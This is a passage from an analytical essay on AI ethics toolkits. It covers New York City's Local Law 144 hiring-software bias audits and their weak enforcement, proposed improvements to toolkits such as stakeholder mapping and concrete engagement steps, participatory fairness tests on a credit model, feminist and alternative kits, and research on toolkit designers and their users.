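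After adopting a toolkit, a company may count more ethical issues while the range of issues its staff notice narrows. Suppose a loan officer knows that many people in one town are paid in cash and so look unreliable on paper. If the form has fields only for error rates by sex and race, the officer has no place to record this. An analyst can sort the issues people raised by source, such as a test result, published research or personal experience, and then see which kinds led to a change.

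Widder's interviews also give a reason to be cautious about records of use. After one engineer, the only woman on her team, went through the release paperwork for one product, her colleagues left it to her every time. The team's forms would all be complete even though only one person had thought about them.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a rare case where outsiders can look for all four outcomes, because employers have to publish some of the results. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice.

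An independent auditor has to calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and report the ratios between those rates. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratios, but this law sets no minimum. An employer whose software picked men twice as often as women could meet the audit requirement by publishing that fact, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. The law is supposed to work by leading applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to buy fairer software to escape embarrassment or a federal investigation.

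Few applicants would have found any audit results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its own use fits that description. Two companies can use the same program, and only one of them may need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null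 compliance" because nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later gathered every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. The number of published audits had probably grown, but there is still no way to calculate what share of employers complied.

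The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* covers, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The researchers can't prove that employers hide bad results, but a lawyer might well advise it, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. If employers do hide bad results, the audits led some of them to notice a problem, and they responded by not disclosing it.

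Other employers did change how they hire. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some to avoid the software altogether, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. *Null Compliance* describes one company that said it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on the people who now read their applications, and the city doesn't require an audit of those people's decisions. A researcher with access to that company's records could begin to measure any benefit by comparing its hiring in New York and in another city, before and after July 2023.

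In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies that published bias audits and found little wrong, whereas the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how the employers had posted the results. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. These details come from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

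The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about. Most test callers couldn't get through, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

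Decoupling only partly explains what happened in New York. It predicts a lot of paperwork and little change, but New York got little paperwork. This is probably because a published table of selection rates could be used against a company in court, while a committee or a statement of principles makes it look responsible. Decoupling may describe the city's side better, because the city had a formal complaint process that barely worked. Shilton's account is harder to assess, since any useful conversation between an auditor and an employer would have taken place in private.

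Widder's concern about numbers applies here. The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. The exclusion is statistically sound, but because of it the published reports omitted a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. An applicant from one of those groups has no ratio to cite and would have to rely on the complaint line.

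Stricter enforcement may be coming. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made its enforcement more aggressive, with more money and staff. The report covers the department's work in general, not its treatment of hiring software. More audits would not show whether applicants are better off. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

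New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) calls for a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring software, affect employees. The report would come closer to showing whether the audits helped anyone, but the researchers would also need data on applicants who didn't get the job.

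## Changing a toolkit or making something else

Toolkit makers control the instructions, though they can't give a data scientist more time or make her manager listen. Many of the problems described so far come from instructions that leave out a role, a date or a consequence. Wong and colleagues end their study of 27 toolkits with three recommendations for makers. They based these on their reading and earlier research but didn't test them, so it isn't clear how much difference the recommendations would make.

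### Three additions to existing toolkits

Wong and colleagues want toolkits to support the non-technical side of ethics work. They suggest stakeholder mapping, in which a team lists everyone its system affects, including people who never use it, because the team can't ask what the system does to people until it knows who they are. Deon, the 21-question checklist, could include this exercise in its item on missing perspectives. Before ticking the box, the lender's data scientist would have to list refused applicants, the relatives who guarantee loans, and the loan officers whose judgment the model replaces.

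Wong and colleagues also suggest borrowing from value sensitive design, and Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) do so in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*. The makers of Fairlearn have also made a start. Since the 2021 sample, they have added explanations of social science ideas to their user guide, such as construct validity (whether a number measures what people think it measures).

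Another recommendation is to help users work with people outside technical roles. Most toolkit makers call for this, but few help with it. A toolkit could include questions for finding out what different groups mean by fairness, and it could explain its results in ordinary language. For example, a code library that reports a gap of 0.12 in "equal opportunity" between men and women could add that, among loan applicants who would have repaid, the model refuses 12 more of every 100 women than of every 100 men. A manager or a refused applicant can argue with that sentence, and a programmer could add it in perhaps an afternoon.

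The last recommendation is to approach ethics through collective action. Wong and colleagues cite Susan Silbey's observation that companies in dangerous industries often make safety depend on the attitudes of individual workers, usually those with the least power. A toolkit that asks each data scientist to be more thoughtful has the same weakness. Toolkit makers could add power mapping, an exercise in which people chart who makes a decision, who influences that person and whom they themselves can reach.

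IDEO's *AI & Ethics* (2019), a deck of four principles and ten activities, could include such a card. Before anyone raised the deck's "Pause flag", the lender's team could use a power map to identify who could end the pause and whose support would keep it going. The team might find that the executive in charge of the launch usually listens to the head of compliance.

Wong and colleagues would also include information on unions, walkouts and professional networks that cross company lines. Toolkit makers are least likely to adopt this addition, because technology companies helped make most of the 27 toolkits and few employers will publish a guide to organizing their own staff. Employees would probably have to get that information from a union or non-profit group and use it alongside the company's kit.

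### Rewriting "engage diverse stakeholders"

A team could satisfy an instruction to "engage diverse stakeholders" by casually asking someone in marketing for an opinion. Here is a stricter version for the lender's loan model, with an invented name, dates and figures.

> By 12 March, two weeks before the team settles which data the model will use, Priya Shah, the product manager, will hold a four-hour meeting with eight people the lender has refused loans. The lender will pay each participant $60 an hour. By 26 March, Shah will answer every objection in writing, stating what the team will change or why it won't, and send the answers to the participants and the executive who approves the launch.

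The fees come to 8 × 4 × $60 = $1,920. The date matters because companies mostly involve users after settling a product's main features, and often only through staff such as user researchers, as Deng and colleagues found in their 2026 review. By then, participants can report faults but can't affect what the product is.

The new step is better than the old one, but it makes assumptions of its own.

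| Part of the step | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Priya Shah | She has time for this and will still have the job in March | Nobody inherits the task |
| 12 March | The team fixes the design on a date it knows in advance | A team that changes its model every week has no clear deadline |
| Eight refused applicants | The lender may contact them, and they can speak for others | The lender hears only from people who still open its letters |
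| Four hours | Participants can spare half a day | People with hourly jobs or small children stay away |
| $1,920 | Someone has a budget for it, and there are no other costs | Staff time, a room and an interpreter go unpaid for |
| Written answers | Someone who can change the model reads the objections | Shah writes eight polite refusals |

The last row is the most serious, because Shah would have to answer objections but wouldn't have to change anything. Still, she would have to write down her reasons and send them to people who disagree with her, which is harder than ignoring a sticky note. The executive would also see the objections before approving the launch.

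Toolkit makers can't write Shah's name into a kit for a thousand companies, but they can print a form with blanks for the owner, the date, the number of people and the fee, and tell the team not to continue until it has filled them in. They should probably also suggest a minimum fee, since some companies would otherwise write zero.

### Letting applicants write the test

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) tested, in effect, whether 18 people with no training or professional experience in AI could offer a lender more than complaints. The researchers trained a simple model on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records to classify people as good or bad credit risks. Each participant first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness measures as illustrations, and the participants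 turned their ideas into tests that a computer could run on the model.

The researchers had built a prototype that let people choose a standard measure, combine several, write a new one, or set rules about which facts the model may use. One participant's measure showed how often the model recognized good credit risks among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. A routine comparison of men and women, or of young and old, would not pick out that group.

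The participants produced many criteria, some about the model's results and others about how it reached them. Some need care. For example, a rule that the model should give sex no weight has the same flaw as deleting sex from the data, so a lender using it would do well to check the results too.

The study also shows how much help people need. When the prototype couldn't express an idea, the researchers talked it through with the participant and wrote the code on the spot. They recruited participants, whose average age was 31, through a university's postings and social media. Each participant spent about 95 minutes and received a voucher worth $20. The study is good evidence that ordinary borrowers can define a usable fairness test with a skilled person's help. It doesn't show that a lender would adopt the test, since no real lender had to act on what participants wrote. Borrowers might not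 manage with the software alone, just as the World Bank's briefcase needed a good facilitator.

### Feminist decks and zines

All these changes keep the usual form of an AI ethics toolkit. Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, is more doubtful about the form itself. Drawing on existing reviews, he argues that most toolkits treat ethics too narrowly, which limits how much they can change. In his view, ethics can't be a box-ticking exercise for engineers and shouldn't be separated from politics. At the lender, this would mean asking who profits from high-interest loans and why some towns have no other lender, as well as whether the model's error rates match across groups.

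Hollanek also discusses alternative kits whose creators accept this. They draw on feminist theory, on posthumanism, which questions whether humans should be the measure of everything, and on critical design, in which designers make objects to provoke questions about the way things are. He suggests that people keep using toolkits and draw on the whole range, from big technology companies' guidelines to feminist idea cards, without overselling what any kit can do.

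Two kits illustrate the feminist end of that range. Coding Rights' *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies* describes a tarot-inspired card deck that groups use in workshops to imagine technologies built on the values of transfeminism, a feminism that includes trans people's lives and struggles. A group could spend a whole session with the Oracle on who should own a technology, a question that a code library doesn't address. The *Intersectional AI Toolkit* is a collection of zines (small self-published booklets) for artists, activists and engineers. It includes beginners' guides to AI and to intersectionality, the idea that forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine.

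The main objection is that such kits are harder to adopt. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed wanted tools that take less effort and fit into the way they already work. A tarot-style deck meets neither need, so a product manager close to a release is unlikely to book a room for it. A colleague who dislikes the politics may also refuse to play. The objection is an inference from what practitioners ask for, since the review doesn't compare feminist kits with ordinary ones.

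There is some evidence that companies can use reflective cards. Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, tried an online deck designed to prompt critical reflection in technology work. They found that it encouraged discussion of difficult topics, that taking turns reduced power gaps between participants, and that people identified specific ways to improve their practice. These results come from the discussion itself, so they don't show whether anyone's practice later improved.

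The objection also depends on what a kit is for. The lender could reasonably use the Oracle once, before deciding whether to automate refusals at all, and then run a code library on every version of the model. A team that has a finished model and time for only one of the two should choose the library, because the team can still act on its results.

### A toolkit that rejects the name

In 2021 the European Union National Institutes for Culture (EUNIC), a network of organizations with local groups in more than 100 countries, held an open call for a toolkit on fair collaboration. It was concerned with how its members work with local partners, a relationship in which the European side often has most of the money. The six experts it chose delivered a set of documents called *Not a Toolkit!*

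In *Fair Collaboration in Cultural Relations*, the introduction to the set, Farinha, Joffe and colleagues share the worry that toolkits oversimplify and apply one model, often a Western one, to everybody. They didn't want to rule on what is right or wrong. Their materials include a glossary of prompts, a game based on dilemmas from real projects, and a journal where users can record their thinking. EUNIC's *Not a toolkit! Fair collaboration in cultural relations* lets users start anywhere and go in any direction, though it encourages them to begin with the game or the glossary.

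Despite its name, it is still a toolkit, and an analyst can read it like any other. Its imagined user has time to keep a reflective journal and won't be put off by words like "decolonisation". One part, the Fairness Checker, prescribes a fairly ordinary routine that follows a project from pre-planning to evaluation. EUNIC itself writes about commissioning a "toolkit" that would provide concrete tools.

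The change of name still matters, because a reader who has been warned not to expect answers is less likely to treat a completed Fairness Checker as proof of fairness. The set also includes an Organisational Wheel of Fairness, which extends the discussion to finance, legal and human resources departments and ends in an action plan. AI ethics toolkits seldom address these departments, whose staff write contracts and approve payments. A version for the lender could bring in whoever sets its late fees.

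When users can start anywhere, a project manager with an hour to spare will probably go straight to the Checker, since it looks like the forms she already uses, and skip the materials meant to make her question those forms.

### What designers know about their users

Much of the evidence so far concerns toolkits and their users, but for *From Concept to Community*, Wilner, Adavi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 designers of 14 toolkits, including *Not a Toolkit!* and the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit. Most of the kits were for librarians, teachers and community workers, and half dealt with media literacy. None of the designers made fairness software for a technology company, so the results apply better to worksheets and card decks than to code.

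Some of the designers didn't expect people to follow their instructions. One compared her kit to a recipe book, because a cook can change the ingredients and still have a sense of the process. Another thought of hers as a prism that shows one idea in many forms. Wilner and colleagues use these comparisons to distinguish between following the materials closely, adapting them, and taking them as inspiration. The difference matters when judging a kit, because a teacher who reads a lesson plan and then writes a better one may be doing just what the designer hoped for. One designer complained that US federal education funders expect proof that teachers use materials as written, which she thought denied the teachers' creativity.

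All 20 designers had consulted users in some way, some of them extensively. The ConnectedLib team, which made a kit for librarians who work with young people, did almost 100 interviews in its first year and then held design workshops with librarians. After the release, rural and small libraries, a large group of users, still reported that the kit didn't meet their needs. The team won a second grant, which allowed it to work with those libraries and issue a revised version in 2023.

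Most designers never learn that much. Six were dismayed at not knowing how people used their kits, and one compared releasing a kit to dropping it into the ocean and watching it sink. The ConnectedLib team had planned a formal assessment, but the timing of its grant didn't match the libraries' schedules. Designers also change jobs or run out of funding. The team behind a museum's kit on community exhibitions had all moved on, and nobody updates the kit now. Other designers update their kits in their own time.

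The real picture is probably worse than these findings, because Wilner and colleagues tried to leave out kits that nobody maintained, to avoid relying on old memories. An AI ethics toolkit would also go out of date faster than a guide to museum exhibitions.

### Local fit or wide reach

Toolkit makers have to choose between fitting one kind of workplace well and reaching many. Common Sense Media, a large non-profit organization in the study, faced this choice with its lessons on digital life. In 2010 its materials named MySpace, then a familiar social network, so that students would relate to them. Two years later, teachers reported that students were laughing at the reference. The organization now relies more on dilemmas that could happen on any platform, which stay current longer but connect with students somewhat less. For Britain, it changed the characters' names, the sports and the advice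 on media law, but its videos still show only American children because filming is expensive.

Comparing the hours that tailoring takes with the hours it saves gives a rough idea of whether it is worth the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the makers of a general fairness checklist would need 300 hours to produce a version for consumer lenders, and that this version would save each lender 20 hours of adapting the general one. Tailoring would then save time overall if more than 15 lenders used the new version.

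lenders needed to justify making it = 300 / 20 = 15

Now suppose that keeping up with lending law takes the makers 100 hours a year, and saves each lender 4 hours a year.

lenders needed to justify maintaining it = 100 / 4 = 25

With 20 lenders, the tailored version is worth making but not worth maintaining, and an out-of-date legal checklist can be worse than a general one. A university or a small charity has little reason to take on the work, because the savings go to the lenders. A trade association is better placed, because its members both pay for the work and benefit from it.

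Adapting a checklist takes hours, but it also gives a team a chance to discuss its own project. So toolkit makers should make only the changes that every lender would need, such as accounting for legal limits on what lenders may ask, and leave the rest to the teams.

Researchers have complained about general tools far more often than they have built specialized ones. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only 19 proposed something for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Most of this newer work is for particular stages, and there is still little for particular industries. The count may be low, because the review excluded papers that presented a tool without studying practitioners.

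Some of the 19 are promising. Researchers designed Farsight with ten industry practitioners, for example. Bogucka and colleagues developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, who thought it was practical and matched the EU's AI Act. Tools like these will also need upkeep, particularly any that follow a law.

Building a kit from a common core and replaceable parts partly solves this problem. The ConnectedLib team divided its kit into modules so that a librarian with one afternoon could use just one. Wilner and colleagues also suggest marking which parts users can safely replace and which are risky to change. On the form for meeting refused applicants, for example, a lender could safely change the number of participants and the length of the meeting. The form should warn against dropping the requirements to meet before the design is fixed and to give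 written answers, because without them the meeting can't affect the product.

### When the answer isn't a kit

Wong and colleagues also question whether the next resource should be a toolkit. They worry that the format itself encourages solutionism, though they don't call for abandoning toolkits. The promising alternatives they mention include the zine *A People's Guide to AI*, but they deliberately leave the larger question open.

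One alternative is a permanent committee. Deng and colleagues describe a proposal by Hadley and colleagues for algorithm review boards, modeled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. A board could include people from outside the company and give them a regular place to raise objections, so Shah wouldn't have to organize a new meeting each time. It could also notice when the same complaint had come up about three different products. But such boards are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources. If a board can't stop a release, it may accomplish no more than a worksheet does, and it would cost more to run.

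Outside groups may need something different again. One of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit's designers told Wilner and colleagues that academic schedules and priorities don't match the needs of local organizations, and that what these organizations need "isn't always a design artifact". A tenants' group challenging a screening program might get more from a month of a lawyer's time than from any worksheet, but researchers can't easily publish that kind of help at a design conference.
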